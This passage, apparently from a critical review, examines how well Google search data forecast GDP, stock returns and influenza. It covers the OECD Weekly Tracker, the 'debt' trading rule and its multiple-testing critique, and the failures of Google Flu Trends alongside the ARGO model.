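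The official-data models start only in week 5, because Ferrara and Simoni use data for the current quarter only. They call the search-only estimates in the first four weeks very reasonable, but have no official-data estimates to compare them with. A forecaster in week 1 would have last quarter's surveys and could at least assume that growth would continue at its recent pace. The comparison therefore leaves out the weeks in which searches have the longest head start. However, Ferrara and Simoni repeated the 2014–16 euro-area test with the figures published at the time, adding the previous quarter's GDP growth when it was available, and report that their conclusions held.

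For recessions, they recommend using all the search series, without preselection or official data. In the euro area in 2008–09, this approach had an error of 0.77 points in week 5, half that of the official-data model. In the United States, it did worse than the official-data model in week 5 (0.97 against 0.84) and much worse in week 13 (1.22 against 0.78). The earliest of these models were estimated on only about eleven quarters, none of them in a recession. Preselection may have failed because eleven observations are too few to show which series matter.

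### German GDP with surveys in the model

Götz and Knetsch (2017), in *Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP*, used a tougher benchmark, adapted from a model that Germany's central bank runs routinely. The benchmark forecasts 15 components of GDP, such as manufacturing and trade, and adds them up. For about half of the components, it uses a survey to help forecast a monthly indicator, such as industrial production, and then uses that indicator to forecast the component. Götz and Knetsch tried ten ways of choosing among 200 search series, and either added the chosen series to the surveys or replaced the surveys with them.

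The table shows relative errors for GDP growth from July 2013 to December 2016. Search data enter only the equations for monthly indicators. Partial least squares condenses many series into a few weighted averages, giving the most weight to the series that have moved with the target.

| Time of forecast | Added to surveys: partial least squares | Added to surveys: LASSO | Replacing surveys: partial least squares | Replacing surveys: LASSO |
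|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks before the quarter ends | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 9 weeks before | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 5 weeks before | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 1 week before | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 weeks after | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Adding search data to surveys did little to improve the forecasts. One week before the end of the quarter, eight of the ten selection methods made the forecast worse. Partial least squares did better at most other dates, but forecasters in 2013 could not have known that it would be the best of the ten.

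Searches help more when they replace the surveys than when they are added to them, which is surprising because a model with both has more information. The likely reason is that surveys were making the forecasts worse in those years. Part of the 29 per cent improvement at 17 weeks may therefore come from dropping the surveys rather than from adding searches. Götz and Knetsch, however, advise against abandoning surveys.

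They also ran a test twice as long, from 2010 to 2016. With partial least squares, adding searches one week before the quarter's end cut the error by 15 per cent in this test but raised it by 9 per cent in the shorter one, although only the test period differed. Replacing the surveys still helped well before the end of the quarter, but mostly by less than in the shorter test.

The chosen series were mostly plausible. For industrial production, both methods relied heavily on "Vehicle Brands". But as Götz and Knetsch point out, Germans might search for a car maker either because they want a car or because they have read about the emissions scandal. The scandal broke in September 2015, in the middle of the shorter test.

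### The first month of an American quarter

Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2020), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, found a clearer gain for the United States. They combined 37 search topics and categories with about 15 standard indicators and updated their estimate at 37 points in each quarter's release calendar. They used the official figures available at each date. They downloaded the search data seven times in August 2021 and averaged the results, so it differed from the data a forecaster would have had at the time.

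Before the pandemic, the first month of search data cut the error in GDP estimates by 7 to 25 per cent, depending on the model, compared with estimates made before any data for the quarter had arrived. Later months of search data improved the best models' estimates only modestly, and made those of an older model by Scott and Varian less accurate.

The order of the calendar favours searches, though. It puts search data before the University of Michigan's consumer survey, although it dates the searches to the last day of the month and the survey to the fourth Friday, which is usually earlier. Interest rates, available daily, come after both. Search data are available almost continuously, as Kohns and Bhattacharjee argue, but a monthly average is complete only when the month is over. If the survey had come first, it might have received some of the credit given to searches.

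The type of shrinkage mattered at least as much as the searches. Their best models use a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most coefficients almost to zero but leaves the few large ones nearly untouched. With the same data, their new models had errors up to 40 per cent smaller than Scott and Varian's at some points in the quarter. All their models most often selected the search series "business news", which goes with lower growth, and "investing", which goes with higher growth.

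When the pandemic struck, their main model underestimated the fall in GDP, with or without search data. Adding the search data mostly widened the range of bad outcomes it forecast as likely. A version that allows for extreme shocks came much closer after the June 2020 search data arrived, but that was at the end of the quarter. Its forecast ranges were also very wide, even in normal years.

### Why the gain shrinks

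These results are easier to reconcile if one treats each source as a noisy signal of GDP growth. Let V₀ be the variance of the forecast error before any data for the quarter arrive, and let v_s and v_o be the variances of the errors in the search signal and the official indicators. If those errors are independent, the best combination has an error variance of

V = 1 / (1/V₀ + 1/v_s + 1/v_o)

If V₀ = 1 and v_s = 2, searches are a rather poor signal. On their own they cut the typical error by 18 per cent, well within the range that Kohns and Bhattacharjee report. If the model already includes the official indicators, with v_o = 0.2, the same searches cut the error by only 4 per cent, and by less if they repeat information already in the surveys. A test on 14 quarters, like the shorter German one, could hardly detect an improvement that small.

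The German benchmark always contains more information than the American starting point because it includes past surveys and projects them forward. Germany's main business survey also comes out about a week before the end of the month it covers, so search data are available only slightly earlier. Differences in timing and benchmarks therefore explain most of the apparent disagreement. The test period matters too, as the reversal between the two German tests shows.

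### The OECD Weekly Tracker

Monthly surveys are of little use when an economy collapses within days. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. A consumer confidence figure published ten days later had barely moved, and the first official figures for March did not appear until 30 April for consumption and 7 May for production. The OECD responded with a Weekly Tracker that estimated GDP growth from Google searches with a five-day delay.

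Woloszko, who built the Tracker, chose 215 categories and 33 topics by judgement. The Tracker compares each series with its level a year earlier, which removes seasonal patterns, and filters out a long-run decline. The OECD attributes that decline to the growth in Google's user base, which has lowered most categories' share of searches.

One country has too few quarters to train a complex model, so Woloszko pooled 46 countries, excluding China and Saudi Arabia, to obtain about 2,800 observations. The model is a neural network, a chain of simple calculations whose weights a computer adjusts to fit the data:

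1. Each of 100 units takes a weighted sum of the search series and a set of country indicators, and passes it on only if it exceeds a threshold.
2. A second layer of 20 units does the same with the results of the first.
3. The network combines those 20 results into an estimate of GDP growth over the past year.
4. The Tracker averages five such networks, because the random starting weights affect the result.

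The thresholds let a series matter more in a crisis than in normal times, and the country indicators let its effect differ between countries. Woloszko (2024) presents pooling the countries as a way to make up for the short history of search data. The network learns from quarterly figures and then takes weekly searches as input, which assumes that the same relationship holds for a week. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because there is no official weekly GDP.

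In simulated forecasts from 2006 to 2020, the quarterly version of the Tracker had an error 17 per cent below that of an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past. Its error was lower in 32 of the 43 countries that Woloszko lists. The reduction was 8 per cent around the financial crisis and 41 per cent in the first half of 2020. But a model based only on past growth could not anticipate lockdowns, so almost any current indicator would have beaten it in 2020. Woloszko reports that the Tracker does not, on average, outperform models with standard indicators once those indicators are available.

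For the second quarter of 2020, the search-based model captured the direction of GDP growth in every country but South Korea, and about 60 per cent of the fall on average. An official who relied on its exact figures would have badly underestimated the slump, but would have known early that it was severe and roughly which countries were worst hit.

The Tracker seems to have ended in 2023. The data service Alphacast lists it as discontinued, with a last value for 23 April of that year. Woloszko's 2020 accuracy figures stop at the second quarter of 2020, so they do not cover the recovery. That period was a hard test for this design because the Tracker had to compare a week in April 2021, for example, with a week of lockdown a year earlier. The same reliance on year-on-year comparison meant that Google's method changes of 2011 and 2016 each left a year-long gap in the simulated estimates.

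### Countries with late or sparse statistics

The Tracker's results don't show searches helping most where official figures are slow or scarce, although the same reasoning suggests they should. The Tracker's error divided by the autoregression's was 0.61 in South Africa, 0.70 in Chile and 0.71 in Mexico, but 0.92 in India, 1.14 in Argentina and 1.34 in Russia. It was 0.49 in the United States, which has plenty of prompt statistics.

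The comparison is indirect because the autoregression ignores every other indicator in rich and poor countries alike. A search model could beat it by less in India than in the United States and still be more useful to Indian forecasters if they had fewer alternatives. Sparse statistics also make searches harder to use, since a model needs reliable past GDP figures to estimate how searches relate to GDP. Search data may also be weaker in countries where fewer people are online or use Google.

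## Stock markets: searches as a measure of investor attention and fear

Share prices are available immediately, whereas GDP figures come out weeks late, so there is no need to nowcast the stock market. Search data would have to predict future prices, which is much harder because traders who expect a share to rise tomorrow will buy it today and push the price up early. Trading volume and volatility (the size of price swings) are easier to predict, since knowing that a share will trade heavily next week does not offer the same easy profit.

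### Searches for ticker symbols

Researchers used to infer investors' attention from trading volume, extreme returns or news coverage. But shares can trade heavily for other reasons, and an article attracts attention only if people read it. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) proposed searches for a company's ticker symbol, such as AAPL for Apple, as a more direct measure. Someone searching for "Best Buy" probably wants to shop there, but few people would search for a ticker unless they were interested in the shares.

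The sample covers all 3,606 stocks that belonged to the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US companies, at any time from January 2004 to June 2008. Google returned usable values for only 56 per cent of the 834,627 company-weeks and zeros for the rest. With x as the search index, abnormal search in week t is

A(t) = ln x(t) − ln median[x(t−1), …, x(t−8)]

If the index is usually 20 and rises to 30, A is ln(30/20), or about 0.41. Rescaling the index doesn't change A, and using the median keeps a single earlier spike from distorting the normal level.

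Searches were only weakly correlated with the older measures of attention. The correlation was about 0.06 with the size of a stock's abnormal return, 0.04 with abnormal turnover and at most 0.05 with news coverage. Da and colleagues take this to mean that searches capture attention that the other measures miss, but a very noisy series would also have low correlations.

Trading records are better evidence of whose attention ticker searches measure. US market centres must publish monthly reports on orders that come mostly from individual investors. When searches for a stock rose by 1 per cent, these orders rose by about 0.1 per cent. The increase was 0.09 per cent at the New York Stock Exchange and Archipelago, but 0.26 per cent at Madoff Securities, which paid brokers to send it orders and tended to receive those of less-informed investors. Ticker searches therefore seem to measure the attention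 of individual investors, especially less sophisticated ones.

Attention can affect prices because, as Brad Barber and Terrance Odean argued, an individual investor can buy any of thousands of shares but usually sells only those already in the portfolio. A burst of attention should therefore cause more buying than selling, and push the price up until the interest fades. The table shows how much higher a stock's return was, after adjustment for company size, valuation and past returns, when abnormal search was one standard deviation higher.

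| Period after the searches | Difference in return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | +0.19 |
| Week 2 | +0.15 |
| Week 3 | +0.04 |
| Week 4 | −0.02 |
| Weeks 5 to 52 | −0.29 |

The price rise over the first two weeks is clear, and it remained after Da and colleagues controlled for turnover, news and searches for the company's main product. It appeared only in the smaller half of the companies, where a given amount of buying moves the price more.

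The later reversal is less certain. The estimate of −0.29 has a t-statistic of 1.69, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.62 to +0.05. The data are consistent with a full reversal or none at all, although the reversal was significant among the smaller companies. A lasting rise would suggest that the searches reflected good news about the company, not just temporary enthusiasm.

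Companies selling shares to the public for the first time provide another test, since they have no earlier trading from which to measure attention. Of 185 such companies, those with high abnormal search in the week before the sale gained an average of 17.0 per cent on the first day, compared with 10.9 per cent for the others. Among companies with large first-day gains, those with a surge in searches did worse over the rest of the year. Both results fit the attention theory well. Investors who expected a good first day might also search more beforehand, but that would not explain the worse returns afterwards.

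Joseph, Wintoki and Zhang (2011) likewise found that searches predicted weekly abnormal returns and trading volume for S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2008. The effect on returns was stronger for shares that are harder to arbitrage. Professional traders cannot easily trade against a mispricing in these shares, so temporary buying pressure should last longest there. The study covers nearly the same period as Da and colleagues' study, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

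### How many ticker searches come from investors

By early 2024, at least 100 published studies had used ticker searches to measure investor attention, but nobody had measured how many of those searches came from investors. deHaan, Lawrence and Litjens measured this share in *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search* (2024; final version 2025), using records of about 2.7 billion website visits that followed searches for S&P 500 tickers in 2016 and 2017. On average, 69 per cent of the searches led to sites unrelated to investing. For "CAT", the ticker of the machinery maker Caterpillar, only 6 per cent came from investors.

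Suppose that investors make a fraction i of the searches for a ticker, and that their searches double while everyone else's stay the same. If total searching does not change, the index rises by a factor of

2i + (1 − i) = 1 + i

When investors' attention doubles, searches for the average ticker, with i at 0.31, therefore rise by 31 per cent, and searches for "CAT" rise by 6 per cent. Using abnormal search instead of the raw index does not solve this, because the normal level still includes the other searches.

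Searches for larger companies' tickers tend to include a smaller share of irrelevant searches, which can create false findings. In simulations, deHaan and colleagues doubled investors' searches for every company on a random day. In 71 per cent of trials, a standard test wrongly showed that attention had increased significantly more for larger companies.

Da and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they excluded ambiguous tickers such as "BABY". That check was weaker than it seemed, because an average of 47 per cent of searches were irrelevant even for four-letter tickers that are not common words or brands. This noise varies with company size and volatility, so it could bias the estimated price effect in either direction, whereas purely random noise would only make the effect look smaller.

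Adding the word "stock" to the ticker, as in "CAT stock", cuts the share of irrelevant searches to about 20 per cent, and investors use this form about three times as often as the bare ticker. deHaan and colleagues have published data on these searches for the Russell 3000. They tested how searches respond to company announcements, so their results don't settle whether the two-week price rise holds. The natural next step would be to repeat the original return regressions with the cleaner measure.

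### The FEARS index

Ticker searches measure attention to individual companies. For the market as a whole, Da, Engelberg and Gao (2013), in *The Sum of All FEARS*, built an index from searches about household worries, such as "recession", "unemployment" and "bankruptcy". The final version appeared in 2015. FEARS stands for "Financial and Economic Attitudes Revealed by Search", and the index is made as follows:

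1. They took economic words with a positive or negative tone from two dictionaries that social scientists use to analyse texts, and collected the searches that Google listed as related to each word. After they dropped duplicates, rare terms and terms unrelated to economics, 118 were left.
2. For each term they calculated the daily log change, ln x(t) − ln x(t−1).
3. They winsorized these changes, capping the top and bottom 2.5 per cent, because search series have heavy tails.
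4. They regressed the changes on indicators for the day of the week and the month, and kept only what these did not explain. Otherwise the index would rise every Monday, when people return to work and look up economic subjects again.
5. They divided each series by its standard deviation, so that the most erratic terms would not dominate the average.
6. Every six months they measured how each term had moved with the stock market in all the data so far, and selected the 30 terms with the strongest negative relationship. The average of those 30 series was the index for the next six months.

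In the last step, a word's past relationship with market returns overrides its tone in the dictionary. "Gold" has a positive tone, for example, but Americans searched for it more when share prices fell. Using only earlier market returns also avoids the most obvious form of hindsight. Some hindsight may remain in the first step, because the lists of related searches probably came from later years, as in Borup and Schütte's study.

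Between 2004 and 2011, a one-standard-deviation rise in FEARS coincided with a same-day fall of about 0.19 per cent in the S&P 500. Most of that fall reversed over the next two days. FEARS also predicted a temporary increase in volatility and a movement of money from equity funds into bond funds. Da and colleagues conclude that frightened investors briefly push prices below what the shares are worth.

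The reversal and the fund flows are stronger evidence of this than the same-day relationship, since people also look up "recession" because the market has just fallen. The regressions also control for recent returns and for the VIX, an index of expected volatility that the Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates from option prices, so the reversal is not simply what usually follows a bad day.

An effect that lasts two days is hard to use in practice because Google's new API has a two-day delay, so most of the rebound would be over before a trader saw the searches. The sample also includes the financial crisis, when fear and market swings were unusually large. Daily market returns vary so much that an effect of a fifth of a per cent is easy to miss or to find by chance.

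### A daily index of recession fear

FEARS mixes worries about recession with worries about debt, jobs and prices. In *Recession fears and stock markets*, Szczygielski, Charteris and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate fear of recession. They started with recession-related searches reported by Google rather than choosing words themselves. They then used an elastic net, the relative of LASSO that Borup and Schütte applied to job searches, to keep the terms that help explain general stock market uncertainty. The resulting index is daily, whereas most estimates of recession risk come out monthly or quarterly.

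One study used wavelet coherence to compare a search-based measure of recession fear with world and G7 stock markets from December 2021 to September 2023. Wavelet coherence measures how closely two series move together at different times and over cycles of different lengths, so it can detect a relationship that holds over months but not from day to day. The version used in the study also distinguishes positive from negative relationships. Greater fear of recession was associated with lower returns and higher volatility, most strongly in the United States and least in Japan. Interest-rate rises contributed a good deal to the persistence of this fear.

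The negative relationship with returns arises partly from how the index is made. The VIX, which Szczygielski and colleagues use to represent market uncertainty, nearly always rises when share prices fall. Searches for terms that help explain the VIX will therefore tend to rise on the same days, whether or not investors are worried about recession. The index helps describe which events alarmed people, but it explains past movements rather than forecasting future ones. To show that it has value for forecasting, researchers would have to show that it improves on the VIX, which is available throughout the trading day.

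The period also covers only one episode, in 2022, when share prices fell by almost 20 per cent worldwide while central banks raised interest rates. The index may have measured fear correctly even though no US recession followed, but an investor who sold because of that fear would have missed the recovery.

### Trading on "debt"

The most famous stock market result in this field is a trading rule that Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and Eugene Stanley published in 2013. They tested 98 search terms, among them "revenue", "credit" and "unemployment", on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 2004 to 2011. For each term the rule compared this week's index with its average over the previous few weeks:

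position next week = −sign[x(t) − average of x over the previous k weeks]

The rule was to sell the Dow at the start of the next week and buy it back a week later if searches had risen, and to do the opposite if they had fallen. The idea was that worried investors gather information before they sell. According to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked, trading on searches for "debt" could have returned up to 326 per cent. Buying the Dow in 2004 and holding it would have returned 16 per cent.

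These returns exclude trading costs. At 0.02 per cent per trade, two trades a week for seven years would reduce the final value by about 14 per cent, lowering the gain from 326 to about 268 per cent. That gain is still large, so costs alone do not account for it.

Choosing the best of 98 words is a bigger problem. Suppose that none of 100 words can predict the market, and that a forecaster tests each at the 5 per cent level. The expected number that look significant is

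100 × 0.05 = 5

If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Words whose searches move together make the count more variable, but the average is still five. (Screening millions of queries, as Google did for influenza, makes such accidents far more numerous.)

The result for "debt" was unremarkable for the best of 98 words. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, report its t-statistic, the average weekly return divided by its standard error, as 2.3. If all 98 words were useless and independent, the best would still reach at least 2.3 about 65 per cent of the time. Keeping the risk of any false finding at 5 per cent would require a cut-off of about 3.5 instead of 1.96. The second-best word, "color", had a t-statistic of 2.2 but received much less attention because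 nobody had an explanation for its result.

They then applied the same kind of rule to words unrelated to finance: 200 ailments, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They used a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and a ten-week average. The table shows the best result in each set.

| Set of words | Best word | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade games | "Moon Patrol" | 2.7 |
| Ailments | "bone cancer" | 2.4 |
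| Classic cars | "Shelby GT 500" | 2.4 |
| Preis and co-authors' terms | "Nasdaq" and "investment" | 2.0 |

"Debt" did not make the top three of its set. "Moon Patrol" also worked over a wide range of averaging periods, which people often take as a sign that a result is real. With 400 useless words, the best would reach 2.7 about three times in four.

The comparison is slightly biased against the finance terms, because there were only 98 of them and the best of 400 words will usually beat the best of 98. It also uses a different index and different trading days from the original test. But it shows that chance would produce a t-statistic of 2.3 for the best word.

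The average over all the words is a better test of the theory because it doesn't depend on selecting the best-performing word. On this test, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed concede that the original finance terms tended to have positive results, which fits the price reversals that other researchers had found. Their second article, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), averaged the rule's results over all the finance terms and every period from 1 to 100 weeks. After costs, the gain had a t-statistic of only 0.37, and there was no gain from 2011 onwards, after the original study had ended.

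Even this small gain may owe something to hindsight. Preis and co-authors chose words partly by how often they appeared in the *Financial Times* between 2004 and 2011. "Debt" was an obvious choice after the financial crisis, but a trader in 2004 had no reason to prefer it. The researchers also used Google Sets, which suggested related words, but its suggestions reflected which words were related to finance at the time of the study rather than in 2004. The test using ailments, cars and games does not have this problem, because all of them were known before 2004.

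### What later data left of the results

Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, ran the "debt" rule again for January 2008 to March 2017. It returned 95 per cent, against 61 per cent for holding the Dow. Nearly all of its success came between late 2008 and the middle of 2010, and the returns levelled off after 2012. Random trading would have done better 11.7 per cent of the time. That figure makes the rule look better than it is, because "debt" was originally chosen as the best search term partly for its results in those good years.

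Zhong and Raghib instead chose new search terms every week. Google Correlate suggested up to 100 terms that had recently moved with the Dow, and a regression on a selection of them predicted the next two weeks. The strategy returned 499 per cent, which random trading would have matched less than once in a thousand tries. That figure ignores trading fees, which at 0.02 per cent per trade would lower it to about 394 per cent, and it includes the years used to tune the model. Nobody can continue the test, because Google Correlate's data stopped in March 2017. Without newer data, it is hard to tell the result apart from a well-tuned fit to the past.

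Searches for company names have not been much better at predicting the market as a whole. Heiberger (2015), in *Collective Attention and Stock Prices*, regressed the next period's S&P 500 movement on the change in searches for S&P 100 companies, controlling for the VIX. The search coefficient was not significant (p = 0.32), nor was it in any of the ten industries. Searches did rise visibly during financial turmoil.

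Later data also support the short-lived rise in individual shares. *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) cites a study by Swamy and co-authors of 500 Indian companies from 2012 to 2017, in which more searches predicted higher returns over the following one to two weeks, the same horizon as in the United States. However, the review calls the findings across the literature inconsistent. It also cites Takeda and Wakao, who found that searches were associated with more trading but were not very likely to raise prices.

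Market forecasters already have past prices, so the fairest test of search data is whether it improves on them. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed gave the same machine-learning system three sets of inputs for S&P 100 shares. The first was past returns, the second was searches for company names, tickers and a few other words, and the third was both. The table's return-to-risk ratio is the average annual return divided by its standard deviation.

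| Inputs | Average weekly return after costs | Return-to-risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Past returns | 0.169% | 0.92 |
| Searches | 0.183% | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.171% | 0.92 |

Searches alone did slightly better than past returns, but the difference was far from significant. The last row is more revealing. If the two sources had provided independent information, a good combination would have had a ratio of about

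√(0.92² + 0.99²) ≈ 1.35

The actual ratio was no higher than with past returns alone. This suggests that searches mostly duplicate information already in prices, although the system may also have combined the inputs badly. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed considered whether the system had simply learned to follow market trends and made little use of either source. They tested this by simplifying the inputs, and found that past returns did better with one method and searches did better with others.

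Searches predict trading volume and volatility fairly easily, but they predict future returns much less well. People may search for a stock before buying or selling it, so searches can precede trading without showing the balance between buyers and sellers, which moves the price. Even for volume and volatility, a search model needs to be compared with a strong benchmark, because both tend to stay high for days or weeks after they rise, and the VIX already provides a volatility forecast based on what investors pay for options.

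## Influenza: Google Flu Trends and its successors

Search data should work better for forecasting influenza than for forecasting share prices, because official influenza figures arrive late and nobody can cancel out a forecast of an epidemic by trading on it. Researchers have also tested search data longest on this disease. They usually try to estimate the percentage of visits to doctors that are for influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure weekly, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a free service that estimated the figure from searches, and closed it in 2015.

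### From 50 million queries to one variable

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they built the model:

1. They calculated weekly search shares for the 50 million most common US queries.
2. They tested each query on its own as a predictor of doctor visits in each of nine US regions, which meant fitting 450 million models.
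3. They ranked the queries by how closely their predictions matched the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fit.
4. They added up the search shares of the top queries and found that the top 45 together gave the best match.

The final model had a single predictor. With P as the proportion of visits for influenza-like illness and Q as the combined search share of the 45 queries, it was

ln[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁·ln[Q/(1 − Q)] + error

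Ginsberg and colleagues gave the program no information about which queries concerned influenza, yet all 45 queries it selected were about symptoms, remedies, complications or related illnesses. They fitted the model to 128 weeks of data up to March 2007. In 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

An early sign of trouble was that 19 of the next 55 queries on the list had nothing to do with influenza, and these made up more than half of that group's search volume. Some were about high school basketball, whose season coincides with influenza's, and the 81st query was "oscar nominations". The 128 weeks covered only four winters, so anything that people regularly look up in winter could fit well. Even if only one irrelevant query in a million matched the influenza curve by chance, 50 million queries would contain 50 of them, more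 than Google kept.

A high correlation can also hide large errors, since it doesn't change if every estimate is half the true value. Doornik (2010), in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, compared Google's errors with those of a model that used only CDC figures at least two weeks old and indicators for holidays and seasons. From July 2007 to May 2008, which covers most of the period that had seemed to validate Google's model, the root mean squared error was 0.58 percentage points for Google's estimates and 0.36 for the model without search data.

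### Too low in 2009, too high in 2012–13

Google Flu Trends almost completely missed the new H1N1 influenza virus, or "swine flu", when it reached the United States in spring 2009. Google updated the model that September, but three years later the new version overestimated flu. The table gives national figures from *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). "Excess" illness is the amount above the normal level for the time of year, added up over the epidemic.

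| Epidemic | Google model | Peak share of visits, CDC | Peak share of visits, Google | Google's excess divided by the CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

The updated model also put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late, when the real figure was already falling, so its error that week was larger than the difference between the two peaks. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* reports that the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 was more than six percentage points too high, almost six times the largest error before that season.

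Google's weekly estimates still accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the CDC's figures that winter. They rose and fell at roughly the right times but by far too much, so someone who checked only the correlation would have seen little wrong.

The failure in 2009 came mainly from the choice of queries. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC employees, examined it. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had supplied 42 per cent of the original model's search volume, and people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. The virus also arrived in spring, when people who fall ill may use different search terms. The original model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with the CDC's figures in the first wave. The updated model, with about 160 queries, reached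 0.95, but Google had used data from that wave to build it.

Heavy news coverage of the pandemic did not inflate the estimates in 2009. The model excluded queries such as "swine flu" because they had not tracked influenza in earlier years. Cook and colleagues still left two weeks in late April and early May out of their accuracy figures because media attention was so intense. The exclusion is understandable in a study of search behaviour, but health officials needed good estimates in those weeks.

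### Why the estimates were too high

The usual explanation for the 2012–13 overestimate is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Butler (2013), in *When Google got flu wrong*, reports that several researchers blamed coverage of the severe season, including New York State's declaration of a public health emergency. Google reached a similar conclusion and changed its algorithm. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could exaggerate the estimates.

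The model could not correct for a surge in searches caused by news coverage. If 3 per cent of visits were for influenza-like illness, b₁ were 1 (an invented value), and news reports doubled searches while the level of illness stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 5.8 per cent. It would stay there for as long as the extra searching lasted, because the model did not use the CDC's latest figures.

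News coverage cannot fully explain the errors, because the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, including many in which influenza was hardly in the news. Critics who pointed this out in 2014 suspected changes to Google's own service. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could produce more influenza-related searches from the same number of sick people. The evidence is circumstantial. Searches for influenza treatments and for how to tell influenza from a cold closely tracked the model's errors, but outsiders could not test the explanation properly because Google never published the model's 45 queries.

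In the critics' most damaging comparison, a model using lagged CDC figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two, with a correction for Google's recent errors, reduced the error to 0.23. Searches therefore contained useful information, but they worked better as a supplement to the official data than as a substitute for it, which is how Google had used them.

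Doornik had already proposed a very simple repair in 2010. It takes the last official figure and uses Google's estimates, F, only for the change since then:

estimate(t) = official(t−2) + [F(t) − F(t−2)]

The correction cancels any constant error in Google's estimate, such as a consistent overestimate of two points. Applied to log-odds rather than percentages, it cut the original model's error from 0.58 to 0.38 percentage points in 2007–08 and from 0.62 to 0.38 in 2008–09. But the calendar model, which used no search data, had errors of 0.36 and 0.41, so the correction mostly brought Google Flu Trends level with that model.

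### ARGO: past influenza data and individual search terms

A more thorough repair came from Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". With y as the log-odds of a visit being for influenza-like illness, and x₁ to x₁₀₀ as the logarithms of 100 search series, the model is

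y(t) = m + Σ aⱼ·y(t−j) + Σ bᵢ·xᵢ(t) + error

where j runs from 1 to 52 weeks and i from 1 to 100 search terms. The 52 past values let the model follow the yearly cycle. Separate coefficients for the search terms allow it to drop one that stops working, which was impossible when Google added all its queries into one number.

Yang and colleagues refit the model every week to the latest 104 weeks. That leaves 153 coefficients to estimate from 104 observations, so they use LASSO, which minimises

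squared errors + λ·(Σ|aⱼ| + Σ|bᵢ|)

With this penalty, ARGO kept an average of only 14 of the 100 search terms each week. The initial list, which came from Google Correlate, included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but the model often gave these terms no weight.

They tested ARGO on the period from the end of March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous week's CDC figure. The autoregression uses the last three weekly figures and no search data. The last column divides ARGO's error by the autoregression's.

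| Period | Google Flu Trends | Autoregression | ARGO | ARGO relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

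In 2012–13, repeating last week's official figure would have been more than four times as accurate as Google Flu Trends. ARGO beat the autoregression in every season. Over the whole period its error was 36 per cent lower, and Yang and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of squared errors corresponds to a reduction of 20 to 48 per cent. Few other results for search data are this large and consistent across separate episodes.

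Part of ARGO's gain over the autoregression comes from its longer history rather than from searches. ARGO uses 52 past weeks, which give it information about the yearly cycle, while the autoregression uses only three. Later studies, such as *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, use a fairer benchmark with 52 past weeks. In that study, however, ARGO also uses electronic health records, so its advantage over the benchmark measures the combined contribution of searches and health records.

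ARGO's results hold up well against the usual objections about hindsight. Yang and colleagues chose their search terms using data up to March 2009 for the pandemic and up to May 2010 for later periods. Using the original, unrevised CDC figures made almost no difference to the results. They also downloaded the search data on 25 days in April 2015, and although the data varied between downloads, ARGO still outperformed the other methods on average.

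ARGO can still be wrong for a week or so. It underestimated the first jump in illness in 2009 because past data held the estimate down, then gave searches more weight the following week. In the winter of 2012–13, a surge in searches made it miss the peak by one week, compared with about four for Google Flu Trends. In the earlier example, if searches had a weight of 0.3 and past data the rest, a doubling of searches would raise the estimate from 3 to 3.7 per cent instead of 5.8. The next official figure would then bring the estimate back down.

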